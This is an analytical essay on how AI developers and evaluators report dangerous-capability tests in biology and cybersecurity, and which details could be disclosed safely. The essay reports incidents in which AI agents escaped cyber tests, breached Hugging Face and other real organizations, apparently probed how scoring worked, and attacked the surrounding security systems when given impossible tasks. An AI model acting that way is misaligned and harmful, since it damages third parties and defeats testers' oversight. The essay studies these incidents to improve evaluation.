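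The launch version outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks, and every human expert on all four. It scored 68 percent on World-Class Bio, a test of rare specialist knowledge, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies GPT-5.5 scored about 59 percent, but SecureBio's April report listed 53.2 percent for a pre-release version of the model. A later version or a different test setup could explain the gap.

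The two versions differed most on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The launch version refused the task. The railfree version set a new high score, though SecureBio judged that the approach it found would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice.

After the limited release, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with harmless and high-risk prompts. The model answered 99 percent of the harmless prompts correctly but refused only 66 percent of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90 percent, using both trained refusals and filters.

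SecureBio does not specify in its summary whether the 66 percent was measured with OpenAI's filters on. If it was, the figure would reflect the protection that the first customers had; otherwise it would reflect only the model's own refusals. SecureBio had explained in its GPT-5.5 report that it could draw no clear conclusion from comparing a model with filters to one without.

SecureBio's scientists also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts "meaningful" uplift on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although the model still needed human judgment. They did not compare people with and without the model, so this finding is expert opinion rather than a measured effect.

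### Anthropic's judgements on known and novel weapons

Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop novel ones.

The CB-1 judgement is a precaution. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes the threshold, but treated the model as if it did. It did the same for Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September, arguing that each was more capable than earlier models it had already treated this way. Outsiders have little reason to dispute the judgement, because it errs toward caution.

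The CB-2 judgement needs closer checking because Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed that threshold. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the conclusion a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. The model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. But Anthropic thought it could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, and might already replace specialists in a few areas. Anthropic added filters to the general-release version that block advanced biology research.

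Most of the human evidence came from small groups. Five teams of three people worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists could use the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic's strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

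Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. The result is striking, but it may be luck. If the two kinds of team had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5 = 0.2). When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead. But graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

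For Opus 5, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Mythos 5, although the two models did about equally well on the automated tests. To show that Opus 5 was weaker in practice, Anthropic described a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in its first run and none in its second. Anthropic published this evidence, but it consists of just three runs. Anthropic also had doubts about Mythos 5, and those doubts extend to any conclusion about Opus 5 based on the comparison.

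Anthropic published more detail in the Mythos 5.1 report, including the scale its expert red-teamers used and a plot of each person's ratings. They rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's), and feasibility from 0 to 3. The biologists' median uplift rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0.

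Reporting the third chemist's 0 is useful to readers because an average would have hidden the disagreement, and with only three chemists, one person's view matters a great deal. That chemist may have used the model badly, asked about a subject where it is weak, or noticed flaws that the other two missed.

Anthropic added that no expert had yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. That top rating closely matches the definition of CB-2. But the line between a 3 and a 4 depends on the reviewer. In June, several reviewers had credited Mythos 5 with design help that "few people could provide on demand", which is close to the published description of a 4.

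*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross CB-2. It objects that the judgement depends heavily on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. It recommends that an outside body see all the unpublished data and then publish its own conclusion.

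Another commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, criticises the CB-2 tests for changing from formal tests into "largely vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones. This is partly unfair to the September report, since a published scale with individual ratings is more than an impression. But concluding from those ratings that a model "does not cross CB-2" is still a judgement. A developer could let others check that judgement by announcing beforehand how many reviewers would have to give a 4.

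### Disclosures that would make the claims checkable

For each of the most useful details, at least one evaluator or developer has already published an example.

| Disclosure | What readers could check | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Number and expertise of participants | Whether they resemble the attackers in question, and how much luck could have affected the result | SecureBio: three scientists with 36 years of combined experience |
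| Hours worked | Whether a failure might reflect a short test | SecureBio: about 22 hours of conversation |
| Model version and active safeguards | Whether refusals or filters lowered the result | Hong and colleagues: a dated list of models, with classifiers off |
| Grading rubric in outline | What a given score means | Anthropic: a description of each rating for Mythos 5.1 |
| Score range | Whether a model could reach the limit at all | Anthropic: 0 to 4 for uplift and 0 to 3 for feasibility |
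| Baseline | How much the model added | Anthropic: 25% for the internet group in the Opus 4 trial |
| Limit or main outcome set in advance | Whether the developer chose its standard after seeing the result | Hong and colleagues: a main outcome registered before work began |
| Dissent | Whether an average hides a serious disagreement | Anthropic: one chemist's 0 beside two much higher ratings |

A full rubric for a weapons-planning task might help an attacker, but an outline need not. Here is how an imaginary developer could report a trial:

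> Twenty biology graduates without laboratory experience each spent 16 hours on a written planning task. Ten used the helpful-only version of the release candidate, and ten used only the internet. Two outside graders, who did not know which group had written each plan, scored the plans from 0 to 100. The group with the model averaged 58, and the internet-only group averaged 30. We had decided beforehand that a gap of 40 points would put the model over our threshold. One grader thought the three best plans were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

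That paragraph mentions no pathogen or technique. A critic could still argue that ten people per group is too few, that 40 points is too generous a limit, or that the developer should have followed up on the grader's warning.

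## Cybersecurity testing

Cybersecurity testers can let a model carry out a complete attack on a simulated network and have a program score the result, whereas a biology trial has to stop short of anything dangerous. Many tests hide a secret string of characters, called a "flag", inside the target, and the model succeeds if it returns it. Testers can give different models the same test, so the results should be easier to report and compare than those of a biology trial.

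Automatic scores still need explaining. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code on the target. A model that succeeded on half its attempts at each flaw would get full credit for about 97 percent of them (1 − 0.5⁵), so a perfect score does not mean that Astra succeeds every time. OpenAI also warned that Astra may have remembered some answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

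Real findings are harder to publish than scores. A model may find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about and have not fixed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that over 99 percent of the flaws the model had found in Anthropic's tests were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Such details usually become less dangerous once people install a fix, whereas a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. A developer can therefore often publish the evidence after allowing time for updates.

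### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model being tested has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

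AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
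|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

AISI did not give intervals for these counts in its text. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's method, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples.

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely, but overlap alone does not prove that a difference is due to chance. If the versions were equally good and their nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more successes between them would appear about 37 percent of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

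Readers can work this out only because AISI published the number of attempts. The success rates alone, 30 and 60 percent, would have made the newer version look twice as good.

Other evidence suggests that the newer version was stronger. It completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the April version never completed it. AISI did not say in April how many attempts that version had made, so readers cannot make the same calculation here. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can change notably between versions without a new release.

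Partial progress gives more information than completions alone. The April version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI also plotted each model's average and range against tokens used, up to 100 million per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

The test network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also warned that the model's April failure on Cooling Tower, which simulates systems that control industrial equipment, showed little about its ability to attack such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network.

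The two posts leave out the transcripts, the exact instructions to the model and a list of how far each attempt got. AISI also does not specify what Anthropic changed in the newer version of Mythos Preview. A separate AISI paper describes the network more fully, so a detail missing from the posts may still be public. The transcripts would be the most useful addition, because they could show whether a model had found a shortcut that would not exist in a real network.

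The human times are also less precise than they appear, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its larger set of shorter tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could not tell how far the model's ability extended beyond these tasks.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

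On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It decided on September 1 that the model had reached that level and published the system card two days later.

A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. An exploit is a way to take advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system has extra defenses. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI summarized its decision in words close to the first condition and did not say whether Astra had also met the second.

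The strongest evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra could use the web, run up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) and read the targets' source code. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defenses and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

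OpenAI did not name the products, give detailed configurations or explain how the attacks worked, because systems might still be vulnerable. That is a good reason for those omissions, but it does not explain the other gaps.

| Part of the first condition | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Many" systems | Successes against one browser and one operating system | How many targets the experts tried, and how many would count as "many" |
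| "Hardened" | The final browser attack worked on the official stable release | What defenses a target needs to count as hardened |
| "All severity levels" | Descriptions of what the attacks achieved | A severity rating for each flaw |
| "Without human intervention" | The rules for the supervising experts | A record of every instruction after the first |

The last gap matters because an expert noticed that the first browser was too easy a target and had Astra continue working. Under a strict reading of the threshold, that might count as human intervention.

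OpenAI also reported results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. On one set of Irregular's tasks, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successes used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

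This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra broke into hardened software. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular also tested without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web. The system card does not give Irregular's time or token limits, so readers cannot tell whether a longer test would have produced the same successes.

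A reputation for dangerous ability may attract customers, and some people suspect that developers exaggerate it. Outsiders might otherwise see no more reason to question OpenAI's decision than Anthropic's cautious CB-1 judgement, especially since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the April version of Mythos Preview.

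The lack of published limits will matter more when OpenAI rates a new model below Critical. In a test on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, solved 1 of 22 challenges, and Astra solved 10. OpenAI has not said what score between 1 and 10, or what other combination of results, would move a model from High to Critical.

### Proving that a hidden document exists

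Developers can use a hash function to publish some evidence of a flaw without revealing the flaw. The function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to find a second document that produces the same string.

A developer can therefore publish the hash today and the document later, a practice called cryptographic commitment. Anyone can then run the function on the document and check whether the result matches the published hash. If it does, the developer already had that exact document when it published the hash.

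In a post on April 7, 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published hashes of documents about unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The documents describe, among other things, attacks on web browsers and flaws in cryptography software. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. If it had already reported every flaw when the post appeared, the last document would have been due by August 20.

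A commitment alone does not prove that a flaw exists. Carlini and colleagues themselves note that the hidden files "could be empty". Once Anthropic reveals a document, security researchers can check whether the flaw is real, but the hash cannot show whether a model found it without human help or how many attempts it took. A company could also publish a hundred hashes and reveal only the documents that made it look good.

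Anthropic's later public ledger helps with this last problem. According to *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Readers can therefore count the withdrawn entries, although they may never learn what was in them.

By November 2, 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, about 12 percent, had been fixed. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94 percent as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of the reports without that review and warned that these might contain false alarms.

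The fixes are stronger evidence than the hashes, because a maintainer who repairs a flaw has usually concluded that it exists. But they don't show exactly what the models contributed. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found cases where a maintainer seemed to have released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw.

Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, also checked whether Anthropic was keeping to its disclosure schedule. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit in its disclosure policy, and another 168 would reach the limit within a month. The policy allows extensions and a further wait after a fix, so the delays were not necessarily violations, but these exceptions also make it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic is late. Garrity also noticed that the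 ledger left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicized in April. The flaw was on the dashboard by November.

Two details of the ledger make it less useful as a check. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date Anthropic calculated or published the hash, so a skeptic should go by the date someone outside the company first saved a copy. The ledger also uses longer hashes than the April post did, so readers can't find the April commitments by searching for the old hashes. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a list that matches each old hash to its ledger entry or to the promised document.

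Developers could use the same method for test thresholds. Before testing a model, a company could publish a hash of the score that would put it over a threshold, then reveal the score with the results. Google DeepMind could have done this with its hidden alert threshold. The hashed text would need to include some random text, because otherwise anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The company would also have to publish only one hash for each threshold, because otherwise it could commit to several scores and later reveal the most convenient one.

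### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published that report on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

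Anthropic took longer to disclose some of its incidents. On July 30 it announced that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public may have waited more than three months to learn of the first incident. When Anthropic published its report on Mythos 5 in June, readers judged the model's cyber results without knowing about the incidents, though Anthropic may not have known about them either.

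An incident like this belongs in a model report partly because a high score may reflect cheating more than skill at the assigned task if agents get outside the test and learn how the scoring works. The break-in is also evidence of what a model can do to a real network, and evidence that the testers' controls failed.

Developers should also publish the conditions of the test. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline throughout each run, which OpenAI said makes cheating and escape harder. Readers should be careful when comparing Astra's score with one from the older version, since a model with internet access may have had help.

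OpenAI also based a new test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks from ExploitGym and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and added that the lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere.

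OpenAI published less evidence for its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the original attack. It cited "retrospective testing" but gave no results. The agents were working inside the company, so the claim also gives little assurance that the tests themselves are safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one of two reasons for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

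Developers may need time to investigate and to warn the organizations affected. They could still promptly announce that an incident had happened, which model was involved and who was investigating, and publish the technical details later. Each model report could then list every incident since the previous report, including any that happened while the developer was testing that model.

### Disclosures that would make cyber claims checkable

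A useful cyber report would include:

- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the tools it had, and its limits on time and tokens
- the number of attempts and successes for each target, including targets that the model never broke into
- the scoring rule, including whether one success in several attempts earns full credit
- the defenses on the target, the access the model started with, and whether alerts or active defenders could stop it
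- every human instruction after the first, and any hints
- the time a human expert would need, and whether the testers measured or estimated it
- whether the flaws became public before the model's training data ended, and whether the model could use the internet
- the results that would have put the model over the threshold, with a hash published beforehand if they have to stay secret during testing
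- for unrepaired flaws, the number at each level of severity, a hash of each finding, a date for revealing it, and the number that maintainers have confirmed
- for each test incident, the dates on which it happened, the developer discovered it and the public learned of it, along with who investigated and whether it affected any published score

OpenAI could have provided nearly all of this for Astra without naming the browser or the operating system. Even the number of failed targets would have helped, because success on two out of two targets would support the claim about "many" systems much more strongly than success on two out of fifty.

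## The security argument for withholding details

A developer that leaves a detail out of a test report can argue that publishing it would help an attacker. This danger is usually called an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

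Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a skilled person can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public. Attackers have to search many possible methods for a good one, so experts who keep discussing one method shorten the search.

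A test report could contain hazardous data, such as the answer key to a weapons quiz. A sentence explaining how a model got around a safety check could give away an idea, and a remark that models help most with one stage of an attack draws attention to that stage.

The term "information hazard" is broad, though. Bostrom also applied it to a company's risk of losing trade secrets to a rival, which need not endanger the public, and he did not try to estimate how common or serious any of these harms are. A developer that calls a detail an information hazard therefore still has to show that publishing it would be dangerous.

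### Four premises

To justify withholding a particular detail on security grounds, a developer needs four premises:

1. The detail would help a malicious actor or attract one.
2. The help would go beyond what is already available.
3. No partial disclosure would keep the detail's value as evidence without the hazard.
4. The harm from publishing would outweigh the value of outside scrutiny.

If all four hold, the developer should withhold the detail. If any is false, security is not a good reason for leaving the detail out completely, though the developer may have other reasons.

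*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes two cases in which public concern about biological weapons led others to pursue them. Japan inferred from the Geneva protocols, which repudiated biological weapons, that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and then developed its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological program. Neither Japan nor Al-Qaeda had received technical instructions, so an AI developer can reasonably worry about publishing general remarks as well as technical details.

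But in both cases governments had drawn attention to a whole class of weapons. AI developers already do this when they announce that their models might help with biological attacks, and the number of hours a red team worked adds nothing to the announcement. Bostrom warns that secrecy can attract attention too, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

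Lewis and colleagues suggest that information is highly hazardous only if it adds a significant capacity for harm "over what is already widely available". Many attacks require several pieces of information, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish.

How much a published detail helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. A few sophisticated attackers would probably discover an easy fact for themselves, so publishing it adds little to the risk they pose. But among a large number of unsophisticated attackers, the same fact might get some past an obstacle, so a developer concerned about novices has some reason to be careful even with facts that an expert could easily find. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* goes further and argues that each citation of a public hazard makes dangerous details a little easier for everyone to find.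 One of its own paragraphs omits citations for this reason.

This premise is weak when a developer has used a public benchmark, since attackers can already read about the method. It is also weak for many tests that involve people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers often study harmless substitutes for weapons work, such as growing low-risk bacteria, partly because direct research could violate national security laws or weapons treaties. The choice of substitute might hint at which skills the testers consider important, but a description of how novices grew harmless cells does not give attackers a new weapons method.

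The premise that no partial version is safe to publish is most plausible for transcripts of a model giving dangerous advice. Readers can't check whether the advice was correct without seeing it, so redacting it removes the evidence along with the hazard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information. It suggests that companies redact sensitive material that is not central to the results, or restrict who can read the riskiest reports.

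For most other details, a developer has options between full publication and silence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four ways to publicize an outside review: disclose nothing, state that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report. Disclosing nothing carries the least security risk, but outsiders can't judge the review's scope, quality or conclusions, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. A developer that discloses nothing should be able to explain why even a summary would be too dangerous.

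The harm from publishing details may outweigh the value of scrutiny. Nobody can take back information once it has spread, and the worst outcomes in biology are extreme. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Lewis and colleagues argue that a danger of that size calls for stronger reasons to publish. They also think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it would be worse than overestimating it.

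Secrecy can also leave people less safe. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed. This limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained and tested the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder for others to find out how dangerous the toxin was.

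A developer can make the same kind of mistake about a model. If a flawed test clears a dangerous model for release, attackers get the model itself, which would probably help them far more than a description of the test. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that outsiders who saw a certain detail would catch a serious error in 1 report out of 50, and that 1 in 1,000 of those errors would otherwise lead to a catastrophic attack. Publishing the detail then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing an attack. Withholding it is safer only if publishing it has a greater than 1 in 50,000 chance of causing an equally bad attack.

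Publishing details about a test can help outsiders catch mistakes in developers' reports. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because models had passed the human experts' score. Epoch AI thought this was probably an error, since the best score by any model was only 43.8 percent. Epoch could check the claim because SecureBio had described the test publicly.

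### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

AI developers have also tried to sort details by hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies and outside experts. It uses an asterisk to mark items whose tier may change depending on the test's results.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What belongs there |
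|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific domain, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, study limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | Groups such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation\*, techniques for enhancing the model\* |
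| 3. Private | The developer and others responsible for containing the risk, sometimes including government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, private datasets |

A threat model describes who might attack, how, and what they would need. Developers may share private details of a model's weakness more widely once they have fixed it, as they do with software flaws, or after a set period such as 12 months.

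The public tier covers a fair amount. It includes participants' expertise, so a developer that followed it would publish more than Google DeepMind did about the outside red-teaming of Gemini 3 Pro.

The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques. Many favored publishing them because a score means little without them. Others worried that this would show attackers how to get more out of a model. Without a consensus, the Frontier Model Forum placed the techniques in the trusted tier, but added that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation or general principles such as the use of tools.

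In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish these techniques, except for methods that would help attackers defeat safeguards. That seems a better rule, because many scaffolds are already public and an attacker learns little from reading that a developer used one.

The Forum reserves detailed interpretation of the results, including what the results imply about risk, for trusted networks, which is harder to defend. The public would see the score and the overall risk level but might not see how the developer got from one to the other. Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the 2025 reports was that this reasoning was missing. Some of the reasoning may be hazardous to publish, such as an explanation of which remaining obstacle a model almost overcame. But a developer can reveal that three results out of five would have changed its verdict without describing any obstacle.

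The Forum's advice on uplift trials also looks too strict. It recommended sharing their detailed methods only within trusted networks or keeping them private. A year later, with their advisory board's approval, Hong and colleagues published the tasks, schedule and grading standards from their laboratory trial, which the Forum had helped to fund. Their example shows that a blanket rule would withhold too much, though not that every uplift trial is safe to publish, since this one used harmless materials.

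### A different default

Under the Forum's tiers, developers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, Canada's industry department), instead makes maximum transparency the default. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance was one of several posts on open questions by members of an international network of government institutes that met in Seoul that year.

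At a minimum, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform
- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, and its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

It also recommends that evaluators withhold datasets that contain dangerous content, and findings from adversarial testing that would help attackers. Evaluators should also withhold some test questions so that developers do not train later models on the answers. This last aim is to keep the test valid and is unrelated to weapons, so it can justify withholding the questions but not their number or format.

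For a dangerous dataset, the institute suggests publishing how the evaluators made and checked it, a general description of its contents and possibly some invented examples. It also suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer, similar to the Forum's tiers.

The two approaches differ most over details that nobody has examined for hazards. The Forum's rule keeps such a detail private until someone is confident it is safe, while the Canadian rule has the evaluator publish it unless there is a reason not to. The Canadian default suits most facts about how a test was run, and the Forum's suits instructions that might work. But the Canadian institute also tells evaluators to withhold from the public anything about a test that "could assist malicious actors", which a cautious company could interpret very broadly.

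### Six details

The argument gives different answers for different details:

| Detail | Does the security argument justify withholding it? | What a developer can safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | No, because it does not help an attacker | The exact number |
| Score range | No, for the same reason | The lowest and highest possible scores |
| Graders' expertise | Only if a narrow specialty would reveal the threat | Their number, qualifications and general field |
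| Elicitation effort | No for the amount of effort, sometimes for the methods | Hours, attempts, computing limits and types of tools |
| Redacted sample question | Rarely, because redaction usually removes the hazard | One question without the pathogen or dangerous steps |
| Full threat model | Often | The attacker's skill, resources and general aim |

The number of questions and the score range are the easiest details to justify publishing. Learning that a quiz has 33 questions, or that a plan can score at most 100, brings an attacker no closer to a weapon, and readers need both details to interpret the scores.

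Developers can describe graders' expertise without revealing who they are. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit anything that would identify individual graders, which is reasonable because experts on weapons may not want strangers to know about their work. A developer can still report that five people with doctorates in microbiology graded the answers. If all five specialized in one obscure pathogen, it could name only the broader field.

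The security argument for withholding elicitation methods is stronger than the one for withholding the amount of effort spent. In one of STREAM's invented examples, six researchers spent eight weeks on elicitation and outside specialists contributed another 120 hours. These figures help readers judge whether a low score might reflect a hurried test, and they are of no use to an attacker. But if a developer published a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, anyone could copy it.

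STREAM's invented sample question asks for a laboratory protocol, with the pathogen and the property to be changed blacked out. The dangerous parts of the sample answer are also removed, but their approximate length is marked. Readers can still tell that the question requires a long, detailed procedure rather than one fact from a textbook. The example also states that the question is close to average in difficulty for the test. Redaction works less well when a question is dangerous because it combines two ordinary techniques in an unusual way. In that case, the developer should write a harmless question of similar difficulty instead.

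The security argument is strongest for withholding a full threat model. It could set out each step of an attack, the points where attackers usually fail and the help that would get them past those points. An attacker who read it would have a plan and know which parts to work on. Even if every fact in it were already public, a novice might never have put the facts together correctly without it.

Readers still need a short version of the threat model. STREAM's example describes a small group of novices, with at most an undergraduate science or engineering degree and about $15,000, trying to make a known, tightly regulated pathogen. It identifies specialized laboratory technique as a major barrier. From this, readers can tell whether the test participants resembled the attackers and whether the test measured a relevant skill. Only someone who has seen the full threat model can check whether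 the developer overlooked an easier route, so the developer needs to show it to trusted outsiders.

McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of information that could be a security risk: detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons, detailed help with critical steps of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens. They also changed or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive. The details that STREAM asks developers to publish have therefore already been screened once for hazards.

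Most of the omissions described earlier are not on that list, and Epoch AI noted that developers often leave out details that seem unlikely to be hazardous. Security therefore does not explain these gaps well.

### Silence that depends on the result

Under the Forum's tiers, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level if the results show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. They should also avoid naming a model if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, unless the model is already public.

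Withholding details of alarming results can make sense for a single report, since a transcript of a successful attack is more dangerous than one of a failed attack. But if a developer publishes details only when results are reassuring, readers can take missing details as a sign of alarming results.

Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and their developer withholds the details for all 20. It also withholds them for 20 of the 80 harmless models, for unrelated reasons such as lack of time. Half of the 40 models without details are dangerous, so a reader who sees that details are missing should raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20 to 50 percent. If the developer always published the details for harmless models, missing details would prove that a model is dangerous.

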